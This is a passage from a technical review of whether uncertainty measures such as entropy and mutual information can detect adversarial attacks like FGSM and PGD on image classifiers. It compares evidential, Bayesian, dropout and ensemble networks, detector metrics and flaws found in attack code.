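Malinin and Gales then designed an attack to change the class while keeping the uncertainty measures the same. It produced the target class almost every time on the ordinary network, but only 45% of the time on the first prior network and 40% on the second. These results are better than those for dropout, but Malinin and Gales still call for tests with stronger attacks.

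### Networks that can answer with a set

The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* handles missing knowledge differently, using a random-set network that can assign weight to a group of digits, such as {6, 8}, without dividing it between them. The network has an output for each digit and each selected group. To get ordinary probabilities, the method divides each group's weight equally among its members.

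In one example without an attack, an ordinary network read a rotated 8 as a 6 with a confidence of 99.95%. The random-set network read it correctly with a confidence of 49.8%, and its entropy was about 1.5 nats. The FGSM test on MNIST gave these accuracies:

| ε | Ordinary | Random-set | Bayesian | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
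| 0.01 | 94.8% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 93.0% |
| 0.02 | 72.6% | 91.9% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| 0.03 | 49.8% | 90.6% | 80.5% | 35.0% |
| 0.04 | 38.1% | 90.1% | 47.7% | 27.0% |
| 0.05 | 32.4% | 89.7% | 34.3% | 9.5% |

The thesis explains that the random-set network's loss and gradient are zero for many correct predictions, so FGSM leaves those images unchanged and the network appears far more robust at the larger strengths. A ten-step PGD attack has the same problem, and accuracy under it was still 89.0% at ε = 0.05. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 59.97% at every strength from 0.02 to 0.05.

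These figures show only that the attack failed to find a harmful direction, not that none exists. Adversarial images made using the ordinary network would give a fairer test, as they did for Bradshaw and colleagues' Gaussian process hybrid.

The ordinary network's low accuracy is also surprising. It classified 32.4% of digits correctly at ε = 0.05, compared with 95.0% for Hummel and colleagues' convolutional network. Differences in training or pixel scaling might explain the gap, so the perturbation strengths in the table may not be comparable with those in other studies.

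### An evidential detector for photographs

An evidential network can also act as a separate detector. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) tested one on Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64 by 64 pixel colour photographs in 200 classes. The system makes ten altered copies of each image, for example by flipping or blurring it, and runs them through a classifier. It then calculates five numbers, including the average entropy and how often the predicted class changes. An evidential network uses these numbers to label the image as clean or as altered by one of five types of attack.

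The full system, which also includes a separate network trained to recognise the five attacks, had an AUROC of 0.961 for FGSM and 0.942 for PGD. Average entropy was 0.23 on clean images, 1.12 under FGSM and 1.45 under PGD. This entropy measures doubt about the type of attack, not about the object in the photograph, so it isn't comparable with the MNIST curves.

Replacing the evidential output with a softmax lowered the overall AUROC from 0.921 to 0.858. This suggests that the evidential part helped, but the training procedure is unclear. Boughdiri and colleagues state that they trained this part only on clean images, yet a classifier can't learn to separate six categories if it only sees examples of one. If the detector was trained on the same kinds of attack it was tested on, we could learn less from its scores about whether missing evidence is a general warning sign.

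### Four Dirichlet networks compared

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, compared four networks that output Dirichlet distributions:

- an evidential network like that of Sensoy and colleagues;
- a prior network, which used pictures of clothes as its unfamiliar images when training on MNIST;
- a distilled network, which learns to reproduce the varied predictions of an ensemble of five;
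- a posterior network, which uses normalizing flows to estimate how common an image's features are in the training data.

They limited the overall length of each change instead of the change to each pixel. An unclipped FGSM change at ε = 0.14 has a length of about 4. They detected attacks with differential entropy, which measures the spread of the Dirichlet distribution itself, and scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, random guessing scores about 50, perfect detection scores 100, and ranking every attacked image as more certain than every clean one scores about 31.

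The table gives their MNIST results at a length of 4, averaged over five training runs.

| Network | Accuracy, FGSM | Detection, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Detection, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 74.4% | 69.9 | 40.9% | 59.8 |
| Prior | 76.7% | 99.6 | 4.8% | 82.9 |
| Distilled | 25.2% | 98.7 | 0.2% | 86.3 |
| Posterior | 79.2% | 89.9 | 13.0% | 50.1 |

All four networks detected FGSM to some extent, although the evidential one was the weakest. Under PGD, accuracy fell much further and detection got worse. The posterior network's detection score fell from 90.5 at a perturbation length of 1 to chance at a length of 4.

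The evidential network did even worse when Kopetzki and colleagues used total evidence to detect PGD. Its score was below 50 at every length they tested, and fell to 39.2 at a length of 4. Attacked digits therefore tended to have more evidence than clean ones. Since u is K divided by S, this means that u, the measure designed to show missing evidence, tended to be lower for attacked digits when it should have been higher.

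Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that none of these networks can detect PGD attacks by their uncertainty. That conclusion seems too strong for MNIST, where the prior network scored 97.1 at a length of 0.5 and 82.9 at a length of 4. It fits CIFAR-10 much better. At a length of 4, the distilled and posterior networks scored 31.4 and 31.2 there, close to the lowest possible score, so they were more certain about almost every attacked photograph than about the clean ones.

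### Training the evidence to withstand attack

Kopetzki and colleagues also trained their networks on PGD images. This improved accuracy under attack, but none of the networks became better at detecting attacks. Training on attacked images can help a network classify them correctly without making it uncertain about the ones it gets wrong.

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tried to fix this by training the network to keep its evidence stable. For each training image, a PGD attack searches for the nearby image that changes the logarithms of the α values most, and the network learns to reduce that change. If no logarithm changes by more than ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of exp(2ρ). This limits how much confidence an attack can create or remove, but training can't guarantee that ρ will be small for a new image.

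They tested the method on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, using AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. Accuracy averaged over clean and attacked images was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the earlier method with the best trade-off. The network was also better at assigning higher uncertainty to its errors than to its correct predictions. Some earlier methods had improved accuracy but made this ranking worse. With three of them, a user would have had to reject 74% to 82% of the attacked images to limit errors to 5%.

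When Sournac and colleagues removed the term that keeps the evidence stable, average accuracy fell to 20.1%. They take this as a sign that an evidential loss on clean images isn't robust on its own. But that average means accuracy on clean images was at most 40.2%, so this version had also failed to learn to classify clean images properly. The experiment shows that their method needs the stabilizing term, but it is a poor test of how a well-trained evidential network responds to attack.

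## Does higher average entropy pick out individual attacked images?

An average entropy describes a whole test set, but a post office has to decide about one letter at a time. For that it needs a threshold. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, write the rule as a choice between two hypotheses:

clean if U(x) ≤ τ, attacked if U(x) > τ

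Here U(x) is a measure of the model's uncertainty about image x, such as entropy, and τ is the threshold. The rule works only if few clean images exceed τ, but a sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high entropy without any attack.

A large rise in average entropy doesn't guarantee that such a threshold exists. Suppose 95 of 100 clean digits have an entropy of 0.02 nats and the other five, which are ambiguous, have 0.8, for an average of 0.059. The table shows two invented attacks on 100 digits that both raise the average about tenfold.

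| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropies after the attack | 40 images at 1.5, 60 at 0.02 | All 100 images at 0.612 |
| Average entropy | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Caught with τ = 0.5 (5 false alarms) | 40 | 100 |
| Caught with τ = 1 (no false alarms) | 40 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.685 | 0.95 |

Attack A leaves 60 images with the same entropy as clean digits, so no entropy threshold can separate them. Attack B is easy to detect, but only with a threshold below 0.612. The two attacks would look the same on a plot of average entropy against ε.

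### Thresholds, AUROC and base rates

Lowering the threshold catches more attacked images but also flags more clean ones. Researchers often plot the share of attacked images caught against the share of clean images flagged at every threshold. The area under this curve, called the AUROC, is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, with a tie counting as half.

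For attack A, the 40 high-entropy images score higher than every clean image. The other 60 tie with 95% of the clean images and score lower than the rest, so the AUROC is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.685. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means attacked images tend to have lower scores than clean ones.

AUROC does not account for how common attacks are, which strongly affects the share of a detector's alarms that are real. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are attacked, and a detector flags 80% of them and 5% of clean images. It raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so only 14% of its alarms are real. If half of the 10,000 images were attacked, the same detector would raise 4,000 true alarms and 250 false ones, and 94% would be real. With 100 attacked images, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% before half of the alarms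 were real.

Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on how the alarms are used. A post office would have people read 575 letters instead of 10,000, which is still far less work, and they would also catch some clean digits that the network had misread. A system that blocked the sender after each alarm would block about six innocent people for every attacker.

A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) reports both for several detectors on MNIST under FGSM with a noise setting of 64/256, or 0.25. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to the case of 100 attacked images among 10,000.

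| Detector | Attacked images caught | Clean images flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptLens (the paper's own) | 100% | 1.5% | 100 | 149 |
| NIC | 100% | 10.1% | 100 | 1,002 |
| MagNet | 100% | 15% | 100 | 1,485 |
| Z-score | 20.4% | 14.3% | 20 | 1,415 |

Three of these detectors detect every attacked digit, but one raises ten times as many false alarms as another. Even with the best detector, most alarms would be false.

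### Detecting FGSM on MNIST

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built one of the first detectors to use dropout uncertainty. They trained a LeNet on MNIST with a dropout rate of 0.5 in two places, ran each image through it 50 times and measured the variance of the probabilities across the passes. As a second signal, they estimated how close the image's features in the last hidden layer were to those of training images with the predicted label:

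K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the list of feature values for image x, the sum runs over the training images of the predicted digit, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. If an attack makes the network classify a 3 as an 8, but the image's features are far from those of real 8s, K is low. Feinman and colleagues expected this density to detect images that had crossed into a wrong class but were still far from its training examples, and the dropout variance to help with images that were close to both classes and near the boundary between them.

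They tested FGSM and three other attacks. One was the basic iterative method, which they either stopped at the first misclassification or kept running well past it. The other two, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, change a few pixels by a large amount. The table gives the MNIST results.

| Attack | More uncertain than the original image | More uncertain than an equally noisy copy | AUROC of the combined detector |
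|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 0.906 |
| Basic iterative, stopped at the first error | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.972 |
| Basic iterative, continued | 60.7% | 35.6% | 0.821 |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 97.5% | 0.981 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.5% | 96.6% | 0.979 |

The 92.2% is the share of attacked digits with higher uncertainty than their own originals. It isn't a detection rate, because a detector doesn't have the original for comparison. A digit whose uncertainty rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 under attack counts towards the 92.2%, but its uncertainty may still be lower than that of many clean digits.

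AUROC is the fairer test, and FGSM had the second-lowest value. Its changes had an average length of 6.22, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.3 if clipping cancels 45% of the pixel changes. At that strength, Hummel and colleagues' network was well past the point where its accuracy fell fastest. Many of Feinman and colleagues' FGSM digits may therefore have already passed their point of greatest uncertainty. The results for the two versions of the basic iterative method fit this explanation, since the attack was much easier to detect when it stopped at the boundary.

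Feinman and colleagues trained their combined detector, a logistic regression, on images from the same four attacks it was tested on, although they describe their method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm". Training on the attacks helps most when an attack lowers uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, only 4.0% of the images from the continued iterative attack were more uncertain than their originals, yet the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.954. The density had fallen for 98.8% of these images, and a detector trained on examples of the attack could also learn to associate low uncertainty with attacks. But their clean class included noisy images as well as untouched ones, which made the task harder. FGSM was the hardest attack to detect on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.722.

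Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, repeated this kind of test and scored each measure separately, again with 50 dropout passes and noisy images in the clean class. They added a closeness score from a second network. They trained it to recover the original label from the first network's last hidden layer, using clean, noisy and attacked images. The score is the probability that the second network gives to the first network's answer, so a low score means that the two disagree. Their AUROCs on MNIST were:

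| Measure | FGSM, ε = 0.12 | FGSM, ε = 0.30 | Basic iterative, ε = 0.12 | Basic iterative, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Variance across passes | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Closeness score | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| All five measures together | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether entropy can pick out FGSM images on MNIST. With a dropout network, entropy picked them out fairly well, and a larger step didn't make it worse. Disagreement between the passes did no better than plain entropy.

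An AUROC of 0.88 still leaves many errors. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would catch about 51% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 25% at a rate of 1%. If 100 of 10,000 images were attacked, it would raise about 51 true alarms and 495 false ones at the 5% rate, or 25 true and 99 false at the 1% rate. The noisy images may cause some of these errors, so a system that received only noise-free scans might do better.

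The basic iterative method behaved very differently at the larger strength. Tuna and colleagues followed a single image and found that its uncertainty peaked at about the ε where the label changed, a region they call the low-confidence interval. The uncertainty fell again at larger ε, as the two-class model predicts. FGSM on this network evidently did not push enough digits past the peak to lower the AUROC, at least up to ε = 0.30.

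### Entropy and mutual information as detectors

Tuna and colleagues' results fit poorly with the argument that disagreement should reveal attacks better than entropy does. Smith and Gal had supported that argument with their blended digits. An entropy threshold would raise false alarms on digits that are merely ambiguous, while a threshold on mutual information should let them through.

They also mapped where each measure is high. They used a variational autoencoder to compress each MNIST digit to two numbers, so each digit became a point on a plane. They then decoded points from across the plane into images and ran those through a dropout network. Entropy was high and mutual information was low between the clusters of different digits, as they expected for ambiguous digits.

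In some regions of the map far from the clusters, the decoded images were nonsense, but the network classified them with high confidence. Smith and Gal show one shapeless image that it confidently classified as a 2. Entropy is low for such an image, and mutual information can never exceed entropy, so neither measure can flag it. In other regions far from the data, entropy was high but mutual information was low, so a detector using only mutual information would miss images that entropy would catch. Combining the passes of several separately trained dropout networks removed some of the confident regions. Smith and Gal judged this from the map and did not test whether combining networks improved the detection of attacks.

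Their detection test used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and averaged 20 passes. The clean class contained test photographs and copies with Gaussian noise. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method and the momentum iterative method, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The table gives AUROCs for the dropout network. The ε values of 5 and 10 are probably on the scale from 0 to 255, which would make them about 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

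| Attack | Entropy | Mutual information | Share of attacks that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 54.7% |
| Basic iterative, ε = 5 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% |
| Momentum iterative, ε = 5 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% |

Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information gives a useful AUROC. This holds for the iterative attacks, although 0.728 is a modest score. For FGSM, both measures performed close to chance.

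An invented example shows how entropy can be almost always lower for attacked images while mutual information is usually higher. If all 20 passes give an ambiguous clean photograph probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, its entropy is 0.61 nats and its mutual information is 0. If an attacked photograph gets 0.999 for the wrong animal in ten passes and 0.90 in the other ten, its entropy is only 0.20, but its mutual information is 0.03 because the passes differ slightly. Smith and Gal suggest that the network found many of the clean photographs ambiguous, which would give them high entropy even when the passes agree.

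Smith and Gal applied dropout only at the end of the network, so all 20 passes started from the same features, which could have limited the disagreement between passes. However, Sheikholeslami and colleagues also tested photographs of cats and dogs and got much better results with dropout near the output. Using mutual information, they reached AUROCs of 0.70 for FGSM at ε = 10 and 0.83 at ε = 20. They tuned the dropout rate on validation images, choosing 0.3 and 0.1, while Smith and Gal suspected their own rate was too high. Sheikholeslami and colleagues also compared attacked photographs only with clean ones, not with noisy copies. Either difference could explain the better results, but neither team tested which one does.

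Sheikholeslami and colleagues then tried to reduce false alarms directly. For each image, they chose the probabilities of removing different units so that the output would vary as little as possible. They expected this to reduce the variation more on clean images than on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for FGSM from 0.770 with ordinary dropout to 0.819 at ε = 0.039, and from 0.810 to 0.887 at ε = 0.078. They had tuned each detector to the attack, but the method still outperformed ordinary dropout when they used one set of parameters against all the attacks together (0.760 compared with 0.717).

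Schweighofer and colleagues also tested their ensembles on attacked photographs. They attacked one network in each ensemble at ε = 0.031 and kept only the images that network had classified correctly before the attack and misclassified afterwards. Under FGSM, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the expected entropy detected attacks best. Measures of disagreement did worse, which surprised the researchers. Under PGD, measures of disagreement did best.

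The reversal may arise because one-step images transfer better between networks than iterative ones. If PGD fools the attacked network while most of the others still give the right answer, the ensemble disagrees strongly. FGSM images are more likely to affect all the networks in a similar way, which raises each network's entropy but creates less disagreement. If so, disagreement works better under PGD partly because the attacker targets only one network. Schweighofer and colleagues expected an attack on the average to give similar results because attacks transfer between networks, but they didn't run it.

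The results of Smith and Gal and of Schweighofer and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Both favour disagreement for detecting iterative attacks, but neither gives a reason to prefer it for FGSM.

### When attacked images look more certain

Entropy was informative in the cats-and-dogs test despite its AUROC of 0.071. An attacked photograph had higher entropy than a clean one in only 7.1% of random pairs, so the model's predictions were almost always more certain for attacked photographs. A detector that flagged unusually low entropy would have an AUROC of 0.929, well above the 0.728 for mutual information.

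But the defender has to choose the direction of the rule before the attack. On the same photographs, the reversed rule would score only 0.574 against FGSM at ε = 5. On Tuna and colleagues' MNIST network, it would score 0.12 against FGSM at ε = 0.30, much worse than guessing. The right direction depends on the data, the network, and the attack's type and strength, which the attacker controls.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested PGD detection under two assumptions, that attacked images would have higher uncertainty and that they would have lower uncertainty. The attacked network's own entropy was the best measure under the second assumption. They warn that this assumption relies on knowing that the attack had made the network very confident, which a defender would not normally know.

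A detector can also flag both very low and very high entropy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, did this for networks that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. Successful attacks that used the network's gradient tended to produce very low entropy. Attacks without access to the gradient tended to stop near the decision boundary, where entropy is high. The researchers therefore treated any image with entropy below a lower limit or above an upper limit as a successful attack. Because there were only two classes, they could then correct the network's answer by reversing it.

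This would be harder on MNIST. A flagged digit could belong to any of the nine other classes, so we couldn't correct the answer by reversing it. A typical clean digit can also have almost zero entropy, so a lower entropy limit that caught confident mistakes would probably flag a great many ordinary digits too.

### Should failed attacks count?

An FGSM image that the network still classifies correctly does no direct harm, and studies differ on whether to include them. Feinman et al. counted every attacked image, which made little difference for FGSM on MNIST because only 5.87% of those attacks failed. Sheikholeslami et al. and Schweighofer et al. counted only successful attacks, while Smith and Gal reported results both ways.

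The choice matters most when many attacks fail. If a share s of attacks succeed, the AUROC for all attacked images is a weighted average:

AUROC(all) = s × AUROC(successful) + (1 − s) × AUROC(failed)

In Smith and Gal's FGSM test at ε = 5, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.557 for all attacks and 0.497 for the successful ones. With a success rate of s = 0.563, the AUROC for the failed attacks must have been about 0.63, assuming both calculations used the same clean images. The small advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) therefore came entirely from images that hadn't fooled the network.

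In other settings, failed attacks can lower the score. Zhang and colleagues found that failed attacks shifted a network's internal features much less than successful ones did, so they may look almost clean. A very weak attack would then appear hard to detect even though it was harmless.

Whether it is reasonable to count only successful attacks or every attempt depends on whether the aim is to prevent wrong answers or to detect attacks. A study that reports both figures and the success rate serves either purpose. The success rate is essential because a more detectable attack can still do more damage. In the cats-and-dogs test, mutual information did no better than guessing on successful FGSM images, so a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 5% of them. Since 56.3% of the attacks succeeded, about 53% of all attacked photographs would fool the network and escape detection. For the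 basic iterative method, the AUROC on successful images was 0.733, so the threshold would catch about 22% of them under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. But 90% of those attacks succeeded, so about 70% of the attacked photographs would fool the network undetected.

The choice of clean images can also affect a test's result. Tuna and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, and used the originals as the clean class. This leaves out the clean images that the network gets wrong, which are likely to be among the most uncertain. Including them could lower an AUROC by at most about 0.01 on MNIST, where their network was 99.1% accurate, but in principle by as much as 0.19 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 80.8%.

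A post office would want a person to read those clean but misread digits too. Selective accuracy avoids the problem because it measures how often the network is right on the images that remain after it rejects the most uncertain ones. Any error on those remaining images lowers the score, whether an attacker or bad handwriting caused it. An attacked image that the network accepts and still reads correctly does not lower the score.

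### Recent detectors and tests on groups of images

Newer detectors tend to rely on more than the entropy of a single prediction. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) measures entropy while a mask slides across the image, on the theory that predictions for attacked images are more fragile. But for four of the attack algorithms it tested, the entropies resembled those of clean images. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) looks for unusual internal processing instead of uncertain outputs. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.982 for PGD but 0.880 for FGSM. The weaker attack was also harder to detect with mutual information in the cats-and-dogs test.

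Another approach is to test a group of images, where a rise in average entropy can be very strong evidence of an attack. Suppose clean digits have an average entropy of 0.1 nats with a standard deviation of 0.3, and attacked digits average 0.5. A single digit at 0.5 is only 1.3 standard deviations above the clean average, which is weak evidence. The average over 100 clean digits has a standard deviation of just 0.03, so an average of 0.5 over 100 digits would be 13 standard deviations too high.

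*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for photographs, using the classifier's internal features instead of entropy. The test compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, measuring how widely the features spread and how they respond to added random noise. To set the threshold, it pools the two sets, reshuffles them many times and records how large a difference arises by chance. Choosing the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed limits the false-alarm rate for a clean batch to 5%, without needing examples of attacks.

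Earlier tests of this type compared the average position of the features and needed large batches. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, one of them detected 91% of fully attacked batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. The new test detected nearly every batch of ten at ε = 0.016. It also worked on batches in which as few as 20% of the images had been attacked.

Rarer attacks are harder for any group test to detect. If 1% of images are attacked, only about 10% of ten-image batches contain an attacked image, and nearly all of those contain just one. In the entropy example, one attacked digit among 100 would raise the average by 0.004 nats, far less than its normal variation.

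Zhou and colleagues also point out that their test detects any change in the features it measures, so a harmless change can trigger it. In a post office, a new scanner or an unfamiliar style of handwriting might be enough. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so the post office would still have to find out which letters, if any, someone had altered.

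## Would more exact Bayesian inference solve the problem?

The Bayesian and dropout networks in the earlier experiments mostly used approximations to the posterior that need little computation, so their failures might come from the approximation. Researchers have given two reasons to expect an exact posterior to do better. One is that an adversarial example cannot make a model confidently wrong if the model is uncertain everywhere except near its training data. The other is that the gradients of the sampled networks may cancel out, which would leave FGSM without a direction in which to perturb the image.

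### A model that is confident only near its training data

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, developed the first argument for a classifier with two classes. Under their definition, an attack succeeds only if the model is confident in the wrong answer. A wrong but hesitant answer doesn't count. They set two conditions:

- The model classifies every training image correctly with complete certainty, and its answer stays the same under any change that doesn't affect the label, such as a small shift of the digit.
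- The mutual information is high for every image that is not close to a training image or to one of these harmless variations.

The first condition rules out a trivial solution, since a model that rejects every input outside its training set can't be fooled but is useless. Gal and Smith give the example of two concentric spheres, each a separate class. A model that treats all rotations of a point alike needs only one training point per sphere to classify every point on both. A model without that property would reject nearly all valid points.

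If "confident" means a probability above 0.9, the proof has four steps:

1. The model gives the right class a probability of 1 at each training image. Its output changes continuously with the pixels, so the probability stays above 0.9 in some neighbourhood of that image.
2. Outside these neighbourhoods, the second condition requires the mutual information to exceed 0.325 nats, which is the entropy of a 0.9 to 0.1 split.
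3. Predictive entropy is never lower than mutual information, so it also exceeds 0.325 nats there, and neither class can have a probability above 0.9.
4. An attacked image is therefore either close to a training image, whose label it receives, or in a region where the model isn't confident.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second condition. That condition needs a small correction, because a continuous output can't be above 0.9 right up to the edge of a neighbourhood and strictly below 0.9 on the edge itself. Requiring an entropy of at least 0.325 nats outside the neighbourhoods fixes this, but that is almost the same as assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they haven't proved that such a model exists. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues add in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) that it is unclear how to check the conditions, since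 this would mean testing a network against every symmetry of the data.

### A test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Gal and Smith then tested a network with nearly exact inference, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the ball a random push, follows it for several small steps and takes its final position as a candidate for the next draw. With enough draws, the samples follow the true posterior, but the method is too slow for large networks.

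They also built a set of synthetic digits whose probabilities they could calculate. They used an autoencoder to compress each MNIST image of a 0, 1 or 4 to two numbers, placed a small bell curve on each resulting point, and decoded 5,000 draws from the combined distribution into new images. Attacks on an ordinary network moved these images into regions of low probability, though they still looked like the original digits. The HMC network's mutual information was also higher where the images were less probable. Both findings support the argument.

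The researchers next attacked both networks with the momentum iterative method. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

| | HMC, ε = 0.1 | HMC, ε = 0.2 | Ordinary, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed by the attack | 14% | 32% | 52% | 97% |
| Labels changed by noise | 10% | 23% | 3% | 3% |
| Average entropy under attack | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
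| Average entropy under noise | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The ordinary network's entropy was high at ε = 0.1 but almost zero at 0.2, where nearly every answer was wrong. The HMC network's entropy kept rising, which made it a much better warning. However, the network's resistance to the attack may be overstated, because each gradient came from a single new draw, and averaging over many draws would probably have made the attack stronger.

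The HMC network was also far more sensitive to random noise than the ordinary one. Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) describe a likely cause in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*. Some pixels near the border are blank in every training image, so the data don't constrain the weights attached to them, and those weights are as widely spread in an exact posterior as in the prior. When noise or an attack turns these pixels grey, each network drawn from the posterior responds differently. This raises the uncertainty, as Gal and Smith would want, but it can also cause errors. More exact inference doesn't remove the problem, because the spread in these weights comes from the prior.

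Arnstad and colleagues use a prior that allows weights to be exactly zero, and find that these networks can be more robust to input noise. They still think samplers this accurate need too much computation to be practical for larger networks.

On real MNIST digits, Gal and Smith found that HMC had none of the gaps in uncertainty that they saw with dropout. They concluded that Bayesian networks need better inference.

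### Gradients that cancel

Carbone and colleagues gave the second argument, which concerns the attack itself. It applies to very wide networks with unlimited training data:

1. Training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the thin surface that real digits occupy.
2. Moving along the surface therefore can't raise the loss, so a harmful step has to leave it.
3. The data don't determine what a network does off the surface. If one network's score for the right digit falls in some direction, another network agrees with it on every real digit but has a score that rises in that direction.
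4. If the prior favours neither network, both have the same posterior weight, and their gradients cancel in the average.

An invented example with two classes and two networks shows what this does and doesn't guarantee. Suppose one pixel, with value v, is blank in all the training images. Network A's score for the right class is 3 + 12v, and network B's is 3 − 12v.

| Value of the pixel | Probability from A | Probability from B | Average |
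|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.749 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 0.524 |

At the clean image the two gradients are equal and opposite, so FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged. But raising the pixel would still lower the average probability of the right class. The gradient is zero because the clean image is at a peak of that probability rather than in a flat region, so an attack that starts from a random point nearby would find a direction that lowers it. In this example, the attacker could make the prediction uncertain but not confidently wrong.

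Carbone and colleagues proved that the opposing networks exist. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) proved that the gradients cancel, using the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process. Their proof assumes exact inference and data that lie on a flat subspace. Digits don't meet the second assumption, because any weighted sum of two points in such a subspace is also in it, but adding two digits pixel by pixel produces an overlaid image that is not a digit. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the gradients to cancel approximately if the surface is nearly flat around each image. The gradients also cancel only on average, so each sampled network may still be easy to fool.

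In a finite network, the average gradient may be small but not zero, and FGSM uses only its sign. Carbone and colleagues recognise this problem and say that nobody has a rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the limit.

Both teams therefore tested MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The variational networks in the table approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution, which takes less computation. Carbone and colleagues' random attack moved each pixel up or down by ε at random.

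| Study | Network | Clean accuracy | Random | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and colleagues | HMC | About 95% | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Carbone and colleagues | Variational | About 95% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Bortolussi and colleagues | HMC | 91.4% | Not reported | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Bortolussi and colleagues | Variational | 97.4% | Not reported | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| Bortolussi and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.4% | Not reported | 37.6% | 33.4% |

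In the second study, the networks rank as the theory predicts, with HMC the most robust and the ordinary network the least. The HMC result in the first study is harder to accept. Random changes did much more damage than FGSM or PGD, and an attacker can use random changes too, so the network's accuracy against the worst change of this size was at most 85.0%. Carbone and colleagues see this result as a sign that the gradients vanished, which may be right, but it also means that the gradient attacks missed harmful changes that could be found at random.

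Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from small differences in the network's output. It too was less effective against the Bayesian networks. This is useful extra evidence, though ZOO could also fail if the output has rounded to exactly 1.

### How a vanished gradient can look like robustness

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind these experiments and found three faults.

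Very large logits can make a fragile network look robust to FGSM. For the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the right digit's logit is p − 1, where p is that digit's probability. If this logit is 20 higher than all the others, p is about 0.99999998, which rounds to 1 in single precision, so this gradient becomes 0. With a lead of more than about 100, the wrong digits' probabilities also round to 0, which makes the whole gradient 0. The sign of 0 is 0, so FGSM returns the clean image unchanged, and accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy.

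Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the attacked images on the original network. This division reduces a logit lead of 200 to 2, which gives a usable gradient.

A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax, but the attack code applied another one. If the network gives one digit a probability of 1, the second softmax lowers it to 0.23 and raises each of the other nine to 0.085. The loss therefore stays between 1.46 and 2.46. With only one softmax, the loss can grow without limit as the right digit's probability approaches 0. Feng and colleagues say the second softmax weakens the attack.

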